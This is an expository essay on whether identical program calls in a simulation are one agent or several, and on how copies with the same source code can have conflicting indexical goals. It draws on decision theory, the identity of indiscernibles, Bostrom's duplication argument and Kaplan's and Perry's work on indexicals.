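# Agents with identical source code in a simulation: several instances, or one program called in several contexts

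## The question and the parts of a simulated run

A computer simulation with several inhabitants often uses one program for many of them. The programmer writes the rules of behaviour once, and the simulation runs them whenever an inhabitant has to act. Someone watching the simulation will usually count one agent per inhabitant, but someone reading the code may conclude that there is only one agent, because the code contains a single set of instructions. The question of how many agents there are belongs to decision theory (the study of rational choice), the philosophy of self-reference and the theory of distributed computing. The answer affects whether copies of a program make separate choices and whether they can have different goals.

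Five lines of code are enough to raise the question. Let S be the agent's program. Its text is fixed, and it takes a signal and returns 1 (press the button) or 0 (leave it alone). The lines around S form the world program, which computes the rest of the simulated world. Here that world is a house with an east room and a west room, each with a lamp and a button. The world also has a clock that S can read from either room and a total of the coins the buttons release.

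```
1  clock = 0
2  east  = S("lamp on")
3  clock = 0
4  west  = S("lamp on")
5  total = east + west
```

Lines 2 and 4 are calls, in which the world program gives S an input, the signal "lamp on", and stores the output, 0 or 1, under the name of a room. A run is one execution of S, from call to output. S contains no random element, so the same circumstances always lead to the same output. A policy is a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs. With two signals (lamp on, lamp off) and two outputs, S might follow any of four policies: always press, never press, press only when the lamp is on, or press only when it is off. S has one policy however often the world program calls it, and each run produces a single output.

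How many agents does the program contain? "Run" is a neutral word for the thing to be counted, and an "instance" is a run considered as an agent in its own right. To answer the question, we have to decide whether every run is an instance.

### Types, tokens and occurrences

Part of the difficulty is verbal, and philosophers address it by distinguishing types from tokens. *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with a note to his daughter that contains "remember" once and "homework" three times. The note has two words if we count types, the general words that can recur, and four if we count tokens, the particular inscriptions. Both counts are correct. Charles Sanders Peirce, who introduced the distinction in 1906, allowed a token to be either a single object in one place or an event that happens once. A run is such an event, so S is a type and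 its two runs are tokens of it.

Programmers already distinguish a program's text from its execution. In *Execution model*, part of Python's official language reference, a function's body is a block of text that executes in a "frame", which determines where and how the computation continues after the block finishes. The five lines involve one block for S and, over time, two frames.

The name S appears in two places in the world program's text, whether or not any machine ever executes the program. An earlier version of *Types and Tokens* calls such places occurrences and illustrates them with Gertrude Stein's line about a rose. As an abstract line of verse, rather than ink on a page, it contains three word types and no tokens, but ten occurrences of words. If two computers each execute the world program's five lines once, S is still one program and its name still occurs twice in the text,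 but S runs four times. Decision theorists often treat the world program as a mathematical object that nobody needs to execute, so the calls they discuss are, strictly speaking, occurrences.

Liebesman imagines a variant of English with separate terms for word types and word tokens, whose speakers would find nothing ambiguous in a page covered with fifty copies of "the". Coining two such terms for agents would be just as easy, and would let us say that the house contains one agent type and two agent tokens. But it would not tell us whether the type or the token makes the choice and has the goal, and people use the word "agent" mainly to talk about choices and goals.

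### Where the question comes from

The present wording goes back to a short post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions* (Skalse, July 2018), which defended the claim in its title. A utility function, as Skalse uses the term, assigns a real number to each possible state of the world, and an agent optimises it by pushing its environment towards states with higher numbers. If two copies of an agent with a goal such as "gain resources" share an environment, they will push it towards different states. Skalse concluded that the copies optimise different utility functions, and commenters later qualified this conclusion.

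Skalse assumed that there are two agents. In a comment under Skalse's post, Chris van Merwijk touched on what makes them two. He was replying to a commenter who had traced the conflict between copies to their ability to refer to themselves. Van Merwijk argued that a difference in location is enough. Two identical worms already differ in what they optimise because their atoms are in different places. Similarly, a simulation's world program will call agents with the same source code in different contexts. Otherwise, he saw no sense in speaking of different instances, because "there would just be one instance of the source code."

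Read strictly, the remark implies that several instances require different contexts, but not that different contexts are enough to make several instances, which would be an odd claim. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the essay from which updateless decision theory grew, describes a world program that draws ten balls from an urn. For each ball, the program calls S with the list of colours drawn before, and S returns a probability that the ball is red. All ten inputs differ, yet it is natural to see S as one predictor rather than ten.

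Van Merwijk also assumes that one can tell where the world program ends and the agent's program begins. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, had given a reason to doubt this. A programmer can replace each call to the agent with the agent's own code without changing what the world program computes. In the house example, the world program would then contain two copies of S's code and make no calls to S. Anyone who counts agents by counting calls or copies of the code would have to revise the count, even though the computation has the same result.

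The remark rests on the more general principle that things which differ in no respect, including position, are one thing. Many philosophers would accept this, at least for ordinary objects. How much it implies for programs depends on what counts as part of a context, a term van Merwijk does not define.

### What can differ between two calls

*Precise Calling Context Encoding*, a software engineering paper by Sumner, Zheng and colleagues, defines a function's calling context as a path through the graph of calls, from the program's starting point to that function. Each step in the path includes the line that made the call, since one caller may invoke the same function from several lines. By this definition, the calls on lines 2 and 4 have different contexts, while all ten calls in Dai's urn share one context because they come from the same line inside a loop.

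The question about agents needs a wider notion of context that includes everything that differs between two calls: the input, any other state the code can read, and where the call occurs in the caller. Changing one line of the example at a time isolates each of these differences.

The input is what the caller passes in the call. If line 4 were `west = S("lamp off")`, a policy of pressing only when the lamp is on would produce a press in the east and none in the west. An input can also serve as a name. Perplexed, a commenter on Nesov's essay, proposed that the world program pass a "player id" at each call, so that two calls of one program could represent two players with slightly different payoffs. In the house, the calls would be `S("east")` and `S("west")`.

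S may also read things that nobody passes to it, such as a stored memory, a sensor, or a variable defined outside its own text. If line 4 is restored and line 3 is changed to `clock = 1`, the two calls look exactly as they did at the start, but if S reads the clock, its runs can now end differently. Python's reference gives a smaller example, a function that prints the variable `i`. The variable is 10 when the programmer defines the function and 42 when the programmer calls it, and the function prints 42 because Python looks up such names when the function runs. Comparing the call lines alone therefore cannot establish that two runs are alike. S can also cause the difference itself. If every run of S adds one to a counter in a lasting memory, the run in the west will read a higher number there than the run in the east did.

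Dai defines the input to S as a string of bits that represents all of its memories and sensory data, so the input includes any state S can read. Under this definition, the lamp and clock together form the input. If the clock can show 0 or 1, there are four possible inputs instead of two, and sixteen possible policies instead of four.

The place of the call is its position in the caller, including what the caller does with the output. If line 3 is restored and line 5 is changed to `total = east - 3 * west`, a press in the east still releases one coin, but a press in the west destroys three. Always pressing then loses two coins instead of earning two, and never pressing still yields nothing. The best possible result is one coin, from a press in the east alone, but no policy of S can reach it as long as the signal and the clock are the same in both rooms. If S reads only the signal and the clock,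 changing line 5 does not alter the runs themselves, because the line takes effect only after both are over.

Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, supposes that the agent's program has access to the source code of the whole world. If S had this access, it could see from line 5 that its output goes to two places, and work out that pressing in both rooms is a bad idea. It still could not tell from the source code which of the two calls it was answering, because both runs would read the same text.

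A program needs some further help to learn its place. It can "walk the stack", which means inspecting the machine's list of calls that have not yet finished. Sumner and colleagues devised a faster method, which adds a fixed number to an identifier just before a call and subtracts it just after, so that the identifier's value encodes the path of calls. In their experiments this slowed programs by 1.89 per cent on average. If S could read such an identifier, its place would be part of its readable state, and S could press only in the east. The design of the simulation therefore determines whether a program's place is part of its readable state.

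Slepnev's own example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the chooser to take that box alone and leave another box containing a thousand. Slepnev's world program calls the agent's program once to determine what the closed box contains and again to determine which boxes the agent takes. Neither call passes an input, so the calls differ only in their place in the world program. A program that returns "one box" receives the million, and one that returns "both" receives the thousand. Most readers will see one agent here and a prediction of what it will do. But Perplexed pointed out that a world program may also call the agent's program twice to model a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two prisoners each decide whether to betray the other, and there the calls stand for two people. In both cases one program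 runs twice with nothing inside it to distinguish the calls, and only the interpretation of the outputs makes one case look like a single agent and the other like a pair.

Van Merwijk's remark has two readings, depending on what "context" covers. If it covers only the input and the readable state, the original five lines contain one instance of S, because S receives the same signal and reads the same clock in both rooms. If it also covers place, they contain two. But two calls never have the same place, so on this wider reading there can be "just one instance" only when there is just one call. His worms favour the wider reading, since they differ only in location. That reading makes the remark hard to dispute, but it tells us little about when copies count as one. The narrower reading does provide a test for that, though a disputable one.

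### Two answers

Some people think each run of the code is a separate agent, so the house contains two. Others think it contains one agent, which the world program calls twice. These views lead to different expectations about choice, goals and counting.

With line 5 in its altered form, the number of decisions depends on whether each run counts as an agent. If every run is an agent, there are two decisions. The east run decides only the east output and treats the west output as a fact about its surroundings, even though the two outputs must match. The two agents would do best to act differently but have no way to arrange this. If there is one agent, it makes one decision, which is what to return for "lamp on", and it should judge each option by the total that results when the same output appears in both rooms. Dai's algorithm works this way. Given an input, it finds every place where the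 world program calls S with that input and picks the output with the best consequences overall. A commenter on Slepnev's essay noted that a cruder procedure works in simple worlds, which is to replace every call with a constant, run the program and keep the constant that scores highest. In the house, the constant 0 scores 0 and the constant 1 scores −2, so S should leave the button alone.

Nesov describes such an agent as initially "nowhere and everywhere", because it has yet to work out which parts of the world depend on its decision. The idea has a precedent outside computing in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, where Leslie (1991) imagines meeting a double who moves exactly as he does in a deterministic universe with perfect left-right symmetry, and asks whether he has "twice the power" he had supposed. If S is one agent, it does in a plain sense have double the influence, since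 one decision fixes two outputs. Someone who counts two agents will say that each has only its own influence.

If every run is an agent, the runs can have rival goals. Each might want coins for its own room, which is the east room in one run and the west room in the other. If the runs are all one agent, we would expect a single set of preferences about the whole outcome. Dai's S has a utility function over complete histories of the world programs it cares about, and such a function can rank outcomes by their total without treating either room as "mine". Nesov, in his reply to Perplexed, found it unnatural to model different players with the same agent-program, but Perplexed's proposal shows that it is possible.

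If every run is an agent, the house contains two agents, a second computer running the same five lines raises the number to four, and the urn contains ten. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem contains one agent who takes boxes and another that exists only as the prediction. Anyone who finds these numbers too high needs a rule for counting several runs as one agent. Continuous memory is the obvious candidate for the urn, but it does not join the box-taker and the prediction.

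The one-agent answer counts one agent in every case, which becomes harder to defend as the instances' histories diverge. If the simulation of the house continues for many simulated years, with separate memories for the two rooms, the east and west inhabitants will come to remember different lives, respond differently to the same lamp and perhaps compete for the same coins. They will still share a policy in the full sense, a mapping from every possible input and memory to an output. But it is much less clear that a shared policy is enough to make them one agent than it was when both rooms had the same lamp, the same clock and no past.

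## Two runs that nothing distinguishes

The one-agent answer is most plausible when the histories of the two runs never diverge. In the original five lines, both runs of S pass through the same internal states from start to finish, so they are exact duplicates. On the narrower reading of van Merwijk's remark, exact duplicates are a single instance.

This reading relies on the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that things alike in every respect are one thing. How much the principle implies depends on what counts as a respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* distinguishes several versions. If "being identical with the east run" counts as a property, the principle is true but trivial, since only the east run has that property. A stronger version is limited to pure properties, which can be described without referring to a particular object. Being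 next to a tower is pure, but being next to the Eiffel Tower is not. The strongest version is limited to pure properties that are also intrinsic, which roughly means that a thing has them regardless of its relations to anything outside it.

The version about pure properties does not imply that the two runs in the house are one. Another run of S follows the east run but none follows the west run, so their pure properties differ. Only the strongest version, which ignores everything outside the run, implies that there is one instance, and it is also the easiest to doubt. Leibniz, who made the principle a central topic in philosophy, said that two leaves or drops of water that look exactly alike might still differ imperceptibly. In the encyclopedia's modern example, one of two new Pepsi cans might have an extra atom. Such hidden differences are a less convincing answer for programs. The voltages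 in a machine may vary slightly from run to run, but the states of S consist of bits, and two sequences of bits can match completely.

### Black's spheres

*The Identity of Indiscernibles* (Black, 1952) gives an example without details that a defender of the principle might call accidental, such as the order of the two runs. The paper is a dialogue between A, who defends the principle, and B, who rejects it. B imagines a universe containing only two spheres of chemically pure iron, each a mile in diameter, with the same temperature and colour. Whatever is true of one sphere is true of the other, including its distance from a sphere of exactly that kind. If such a universe is possible, two things can share all their pure properties.

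A looks for a difference between the spheres. A traveller could name them Castor and Pollux, and then only Pollux would be at a distance from Castor. B answers that a traveller would change the universe, and that nobody has named anything in the universe he described. A points out that the spheres are in different places. B replies that, with nothing else in the universe, the only reason to call the places different is that different spheres occupy them. A also argues that it is meaningless to suppose there are two things if nobody could ever verify it. B replies that we can know there are two things without being able to tell them apart. His example is a pair of similar magnetic poles close together, which produces a characteristic field that reveals there are two poles even if nobody can examine either one separately.

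B then imagines a fuller universe in which everything has a twin on the opposite side of a central point, so that two Napoleons lose two battles of Waterloo. We can put a computer on each side and have both run S on the same signal at the same moment. Neither run comes first, and neither has any relation that the other lacks. Still, there are two machines, each using its own electricity, and most people would say that S runs twice.

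Ian Hacking and John O'Leary-Hawthorne replied to Black that his description fits a universe with one sphere at a distance from itself equally well. Applied to programs, the reply would be that S runs once, in two places. *Back to Black* (Calosi and Varzi 2016) continues the dialogue to test this reply. Its B compares a world that contains seven particles, one of each basic kind, with a world in which each of the seven is in many places at once. If A says the two worlds differ, B can claim that a world with two spheres differs from a world with one in the same way. If A says they don't, a sphere in two places is no different from a sphere in one, and A has only repeated that there cannot be two. Someone who speaks of one run in two places has the same problem. They would naturally explain how this differs from one run in one place by mentioning the second machine and the electricity it uses,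 but these were the grounds for counting two runs.

Simon Saunders pointed out that each sphere is at a distance from the other but not from itself, a relation that makes them "weakly discernible". Even so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the spheres still share all their pure properties, so Black's counterexample stands. Michael Della Rocca defends the principle by arguing that if two things could share all their pure properties, nothing would explain why there are two of them. The obvious explanation for the two runs in the house is that the world program calls S on two different lines. But this explanation relies on place, which the narrower reading of "context" leaves out.

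It is therefore hard to maintain that the house contains only one run, because two executions are two events however closely they match. But van Merwijk could still be right about instances if nothing about a matching run makes it another agent. Ordinary programming practice gives this idea some support.

### Computing once and using the result twice

A function has no side effects if calling it changes nothing in the world except through the value it returns. If S is such a function, and its output depends only on the signal and the clock, a compiler (the software that translates code for the machine) can work out that lines 2 and 4 must give the same result. It may then arrange for S to run once. A cache, which is a store of earlier results, can do the same while the program is running. The house then works like this:

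```
1  clock  = 0
2  answer = S("lamp on")
3  east   = answer
4  west   = answer
5  total  = east + west
```

The lamps, buttons and coins are the same as before. If S presses, the total is still two coins, although S has run only once. The total shows only that the world program used S's output twice, so nobody can infer from it that S ran twice. This differs from the magnetic case, where B could infer two poles from their joint field.

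Abelson and Sussman's textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, which Source Academy hosts in a JavaScript edition, explains when such a replacement is safe. Two identical commands create two functions, D1 and D2, each of which subtracts its input from 25. Either could replace the other in any computation without changing the result, so they can be called the same. Two other identical commands create W1 and W2, each of which keeps its own balance, starting at 25, and lowers it with every withdrawal. Withdrawing 20 from W1 leaves 5, and withdrawing 20 again leaves −15. A first withdrawal of 20 from W2 then leaves 5, so W1 and W2 are not interchangeable. In another of its examples, Peter and Paul have either a separate bank account each or one joint account. If they could only look at their balances and never change them, it would not matter whether there were two accounts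 or one.

S without side effects is like an account that nobody can change. Suppose instead that every run of S also rings a bell that S cannot hear. The runs still have identical internal states, but two runs ring the bell twice, so the compiler can no longer merge them without changing what happens in the house. The number of runs can therefore affect the world even when the runs are exact duplicates.

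If every run is an agent, merging the two runs when there is no bell removes an agent. The house loses an inhabitant although nothing in its history changes, and the number of inhabitants depends on a compiler setting that the simulation's author may never have looked at. If the cache still holds an answer from last year, today's house has two working buttons but no run of S, so by this count it is uninhabited. Counting calls in the original source code would keep the number at two whatever the machine does, but calls are no more secure as a basis for counting because, as Nesov points out, a programmer can remove them.

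None of this affects what S should do. Pressing earns two coins whether the machine runs S twice or once, and an agent that judges its options by their total consequences can ignore the number of runs. But the number would matter if a run had value in itself, for example because it involved an experience.

### Duplication and unification

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and defends Duplication. He sets aside the question of how many persons there are, since one person might have two matching experiences at once, or two persons might share a single experience. Even if Duplication is correct, therefore, it does not settle how many agents there are.

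Bostrom argues mainly from the consequences of the two views. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain gives us no reason not to make the copy. Bostrom finds this hard to believe, and he thinks the problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, as cosmological data suggest. In an infinite universe, chance processes would produce every possible state of a human brain somewhere. According to Unification, every possible experience would then exist whatever we did, and we couldn't cause or prevent any pain.

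Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine a natural explanation of why measurements are evidence. Suppose the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin. In a sufficiently large universe, some observers will wrongly measure 3.1, but many more will measure 2.7. Unification counts each precise kind of experience only once, however many brains have it, so the wrong measurement would be as common an experience as the right one. Finally, he points out that it would be odd for your brain to start producing experience at 10:32 pm because it had entered a state that occurs nowhere else, and to stop at 10:34 because its next states had already occurred in some distant galaxy.

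On a mailing list in April 2008, a contributor signing as Bruno dismissed the argument about an infinite universe as wishful thinking. He thought ethics could survive even if all experiences occur, because some histories are rarer than others. We can't conclude that we are able to affect how much pain there is just because the alternative would be unwelcome. Bostrom has a partial answer, since he holds that part of what Duplication means may be its implications for ethics and evidence. This makes his argument more defensible, but it also makes Duplication less like a discovery about brains and more like a policy for adding up suffering and weighing evidence.

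Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification that Bostrom found. He imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with identical sensory inputs. A surgeon swaps one small part after another between them until all the matter has changed ends. If you are one of the brains, there is no moment when you cross the table, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff seems to conclude that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two experiences throughout, one at each end of the table, whether we say that the brains changed places or that they exchanged their matter.

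If S were complex enough to have experiences, whether the compiler should merge the two runs would be a moral question. Suppose S is in pain during both runs. According to Duplication, merging them halves the pain, while according to Unification it only saves computing time.

### Halfway between one and two

Some people think the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and therefore cannot matter. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the "Ignore-Copies" view.

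Bostrom tackles the difficulty by splitting one computer into two. The computer, made of copper wires and other components, runs a mind and its virtual surroundings. We first imagine a plane that divides every wire and component lengthwise, with no current crossing it, then insert an insulating sheet along the plane, and finally move the two halves far apart. If Duplication is true, this process begins with one stream of experience and ends with two. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and neither does moving halves that already work independently, so the second stream must begin when we insert the insulation.

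The insulation changes only what would happen if something went wrong, not how current actually flows. Without it, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half. With it, the halves would compute separately if they received different inputs. On this view, two runs can be distinct without differing in any way, as long as each would respond to its own input. This test is stricter than requiring two calls but less strict than van Merwijk's. The original house passes because changing the signal on line 4 would affect only the west run. The merged version fails because it has only one run.

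Insulation can also be incomplete. If we duplicate and insulate single components whose outputs immediately rejoin, each duplicated piece is far too simple to have an experience. As the separate sections grow, one will eventually be large enough, and stay separate long enough, to duplicate part of the experience. Bostrom counts a duplicated section if it would have produced an experience on its own.

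A leaky sheet is more puzzling. Suppose it lets signals across at random, but by luck none crosses during an entire run. The halves have worked separately, though nothing ensured that they would. Bostrom suggests that there may be degrees of duplication here, and wonders whether we should speak of, say, 1.78 experiences. A single computer raises the same problem if its components follow their rules only with a certain probability, because it may still get through a run without an error. It clearly executes the program if the components are almost perfectly reliable, but only matches it by chance if their outputs are random. Bostrom sees no sharp boundary between these extremes, so he proposes that a machine somewhere in the middle might support 0.85 of a mind. He compares this to the length of a stick, which need not be a whole number. But the comparison is easier to accept for an amount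 of pain than for a number of agents, because it is unclear what 0.85 of a decision would be.

### A computer that only copies

Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, ask which machines we should count as observers when we work out which observer we are likely to be. They begin with computers that do every computation twice for reliability, such as Tandem computers. If duplicates count separately, a simulated person on such a machine is two observers, so the number of observers depends on how an engineer chose to prevent faults.

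Schneider and Olum think counting duplicates as one is worse. If a fault displaces a single simulated atom in one of 100 matching simulations, one observer becomes two, although nobody involved could notice. The effect can be large. For example, ten groups of 100 matching simulations could each bet on a different horse in a ten-horse race. If duplicates count as one, there are ten observers, one of whom will win. After the race, the program makes a tiny, unnoticeable change to each of the 100 simulations that backed the winner, so that no two of them match. There are then 109 observers, of whom 100 are winners. Schneider and Olum conclude that duplicates should count separately after all.

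This leads Schneider and Olum to compare two computers with the same kind of memory and processor. The first calculates each state of a simulated brain from the state before. The second merely copies each state from the first computer. It goes through the same sequence of states, but none of its states produces the next, which seems a good reason not to count it as an observer. Schneider and Olum test this reason with two variants. In one, the second computer copies the new state, then calculates the same state from a saved copy of the previous one and stores the result. In the other, it calculates the state and then overwrites it with a copy. Either way, the last step puts data into a memory that already contains the same data. It is hard to believe that the order of the two steps decides whether there is an observer.

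Bostrom's test suggests that the order of copying and calculating may matter. Suppose that one bit in the second computer's memory flips by accident. If the computer copies first and then calculates from its own previous state, the error will affect the next state and can persist, so the computer can diverge from the first. If it calculates first and then copies, the next copy will erase the error. By this test, the second computer performs a separate run only if it copies first. A drawback is that the number of minds then depends on what an error would do, even if no error ever occurs.

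Anyone unwilling to accept that consequence needs a different criterion. If copying states from another computer is enough, copying them from a magnetic tape might be enough too, and then it is unclear why anyone needs to read the tape. The tape could even be compressed to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, since each state follows from the one before and a reading program could work out the state for each number. Schneider and Olum see no clear criterion for excluding any of these cases and find this deeply troubling.

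### One copy for certain or a hundred by chance

Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, asks what identical copies are worth. A being called Omega tells you that you and everyone else live in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it are running in different parts of the universe. The copies do not communicate, but they have always matched and almost certainly always will. The organisation running them is short of money, and Omega lets you choose between two options. Under option A, the organisation shuts down 99 copies and keeps one running until the end of the universe. Under option B, it gambles its remaining money. It has a 1 in 100 chance of keeping all the copies running, and otherwise loses them all.

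Both options leave one copy on average, since 0.01 × 100 = 1. Let V(n) be the value of keeping n copies, with V(0) = 0. Option A is worth V(1), and option B is worth 0.01 × V(100). If every copy adds the same value, V(100) is 100 times V(1), and the options are equally good. Dai prefers A, as do most commenters on his post. Anyone who ranks the options by expected value and prefers A must think that 100 copies are worth less than 100 times as much as one. This conflicts with the usual form of utilitarianism, which values each individual independently and adds up the results.

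One commenter attributed his preference for A to ordinary risk aversion. Another replied that people avoid risking money because their first hundred dollars are worth more to them than their last. For copies, this explanation works only if the first copy is worth more than the hundredth, which is what needs to be explained.

Another commenter saw the preference as self-interest, which a truly impartial utilitarian would not share. But if you care only about the copy you are, you should be indifferent, because that copy has a 1 in 100 chance of surviving under either option. Self-interest favours A only if you count any copy's survival as your own, which comes close to treating all the copies as one person.

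Not everyone preferred A. Someone who joined the discussion 13 years later thought B was obviously right, because a heroic gamble that everyone shares is nobler than the certain death of 99. Another commenter thought it would be reasonable not to care whether A or B happened if somebody else was certain to keep 50 further copies running. He then added an option C, switching off all 100 copies and spending the money on a good time. He still thought A and B were better than C, so he did not regard the extra copies as worthless.

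Dai asked whether the preference for A reflects a belief in Unification or the view that two identical streams of experience are not twice as valuable as one. Another possible reason to prefer A comes from a commenter who said he valued both the existence of his universe's pattern in at least one place and the survival of his own copy. His copy's chances are the same under both options, so his concern for the pattern favours A. A more impartial version would assign value b to the existence of at least one copy and value c to each copy, so that V(n) = b + cn whenever n is at least 1. Option A is then worth b + c and option B is worth 0.01b + c, so A is better if b is positive. If 50 other copies are safe, b is secured whichever option is chosen, so A and B are equally good and both are better than C, as the defender of indifference thought.

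Someone who values copies in this way can prefer A and still agree with Bostrom that duplicating a brain in pain doubles the amount of pain. The preference for A is therefore compatible with both Duplication and Unification, so we can't use it to decide whether 100 matching runs are 100 agents or one.

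## How the same code comes to have different goals

Omega's offer was about what copies are worth, but copies may also want things for themselves, and then one copy's gain can be another's loss. Suppose S follows the rule "maximise the resources I control", and ten coins lie in the hall between the east and west rooms. If the two inhabitants share the coins, each gets 5. If one grabs while the other holds back, the grabber gets all 10. If both grab, they lose four coins in the fight and each ends up with 3. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Before asking how copies should play it, we need to know what each of them wants.

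To apply the rule, S has to give every outcome a number. Take the outcome in which the east inhabitant has all ten coins. The words of the rule do not yet give it a number, because they leave open whose coins to count. In the east run, "I" refers to the east inhabitant, so the rule becomes "maximise the resources the east inhabitant controls" and the outcome scores 10. In the west run, "I" refers to the west inhabitant, and the same outcome scores 0. Repeating this for each outcome gives two lists of numbers:

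| Outcome | Utility in the east run | Utility in the west run |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 5 | 5 |
| East grabs, west holds back | 10 | 0 |
| West grabs, east holds back | 0 | 10 |
| Both grab and fight | 3 | 3 |

Each column is a utility function in Skalse's sense. Both rank sharing above fighting, but they rank the two middle rows in opposite orders.

Robert Miles wrote in a comment on Skalse's post that the expression in the source code does not map world states to numbers, as a utility function would, until somebody specifies the agent, because "me" and "I" are undefined. Another commenter, Vaniver, compared such words to pointers, which are stored addresses of data. Alice wants dollars in her wallet and her clone Bob wants dollars in his, because cloning Alice does not make both pointers lead to the same wallet. Vaniver could not see how to create such a conflict without pointers that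 lead to different places, and so was unsure how far Skalse's argument extends.

A rule that names its beneficiary has no such pointer. If S contained the rule "maximise the coins in the east room", both runs would have the utilities in the east column, and the west inhabitant would carry its coins across the hall to the east room.

### Self in a shared program

Computer scientists meet the same problem when they describe systems in which many agents follow one program. Gurevich (1995), in *Evolving Algebras 1993*, illustrates it with the dining philosophers, a puzzle that goes back to Edsger Dijkstra. Each philosopher has a number and a fork. To eat, a philosopher needs their own fork and that of the philosopher with the next number, and two philosophers cannot use the same fork at once. Intuitively, the philosophers all follow one program, although we could write a separate one for each.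 The shared program has to mention "my fork", which is a different fork for each philosopher.

Evolving algebras, now called abstract state machines, describe a computation as a series of global states. Each state is a set of objects together with the current values of functions, such as whether each fork is up or down. Gurevich makes every agent one of these objects and adds a symbol, Self, which each agent interprets as itself. The shared program can refer to Self as "Me". A thinking philosopher who finds Fork(Me) and Fork(Me+1) both down raises them and eats. An eating philosopher puts both forks down and thinks. No instruction can change the value of Self, so philosopher 0 cannot become philosopher 1 by rewriting a variable.

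Let G be the global state. An agent a has a view of G, which keeps the values of all the other symbols in a's program as they are in G and adds that Self denotes a. The agent moves by applying its program to this view:

```
Updates(a, G) = Updates(Prog(a), View_a(G))
```

Suppose there are three philosophers, all thinking, with every fork down. Philosopher 0 would move by picking up forks 0 and 1, and philosopher 1 by picking up forks 1 and 2. The two run the same program in the same global state, and their views differ only in what Self denotes. That difference is enough to make them conflict over fork 1.

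Gurevich's agents have programs rather than utility functions, but we can use his term Me to define the two columns of the table. Let Coins(x) be the number of coins x holds in the final state, and let every run of S try to maximise Coins(Me). Coins(Me) equals Coins(east) in the east inhabitant's view and Coins(west) in the west inhabitant's view.

The device can't be used to determine how many agents there are. For Gurevich, an object is an agent if the global state assigns it a program, so whoever writes down the state decides whether it contains one philosopher or five. His agents can also read the value of Self and use it in their instructions, which may help copies coordinate. In the original house, S can't read anything that identifies its room. It is less obvious that "I" can refer to different inhabitants when the two runs are exact duplicates.

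### One rule, two referents

An indexical is a word such as "I" or "here" whose reference depends on who uses it and where. Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977) distinguishes two kinds of meaning for such words. A word's character is the rule that competent speakers know, which for "I" is that it refers to the speaker or writer. Its content is what it contributes on a particular occasion. A character is a function from contexts to contents, and a content is a function from possible circumstances to extensions, which for sentences are truth values. If you and I both say "I am getting bored", our sentences have the same character but different contents, and one may be true while the other is false.

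S's rule fits this scheme if we replace truth values with numbers. The rule has a single character, which S's text fixes. The context is a run, and it determines the rule's content, which is a column of the table. The run and an outcome together determine a single number in that column.

Kaplan also describes a case of near-exact duplicates, in which we raise identical twins, Castor and Pollux, under matching conditions and correct their brains whenever they begin to differ. Each sincerely says "My brother was born before I was", but only Castor is right. Kaplan concludes that the twins are in the same cognitive state but believe different things. He stipulates that neither twin uses a proper name for himself or his brother, because a twin who thought "I am Castor" would no longer match the other.

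Two exact duplicates of S can have conflicting goals in the same way. Their internal states match throughout, but one run's output moves the east inhabitant's hands and the other's moves the west inhabitant's. The place of the call, which S cannot read, determines which coins "the resources I control" refers to. On the narrower reading of van Merwijk's remark, which ignores place, the two runs are one instance of S, and that instance would have both columns of the table as its utility functions.

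Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, asks what indexicals such as "I" add to an explanation of behaviour. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The sack was in his own cart. He believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped searching only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". The explanation fails if "John Perry" replaces "I", because the belief that John Perry is making a mess would not make him check his own cart unless he also believed "I am John Perry". If he had seen himself in a mirror and not recognised himself, he might have thought "he is making a mess" and pushed his cart faster.

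Perry's solution, which he developed from Kaplan's distinction, separates the state a believer is in from what the believer thereby believes. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same kind of state, and we can expect each to look in their own cart. But each has a belief about a different person. In another of Perry's examples, which Kaplan quotes, you and I each think "A bear is about to attack me", and we both roll up in a ball. If instead we both believe that the bear is about to attack me, I roll up and you run for help.

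Matching behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a shared goal. Two runs of S that receive the same input will both grab or both hold back, whatever their goals. If both grab, each is trying to bring about an outcome the other ranks last.

Some philosophers deny that indexicals are essential to explaining action. Cappelen and Dever argued in 2013 that the whole topic is an illusion. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that there are, at least in the sense he had in mind, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* calls his answer to Cappelen and Dever "devastating". Skalse's claim does not depend on this dispute, because it requires only that some part of S's goal take a different value in different runs, and an ordinary input containing the name of the room could do that.

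### Worlds with a marked individual

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more, even though he already knew every fact about the world. A run of S that can read the world program's entire source code but cannot determine its own place in it is in a similar position.

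Lewis extends the example to desire. The gods find their world very good and want to live in exactly that world, but neither cares which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have an extra desire without preferring a different world. To represent that desire, we need a utility function that can give different numbers to two positions in the same world.

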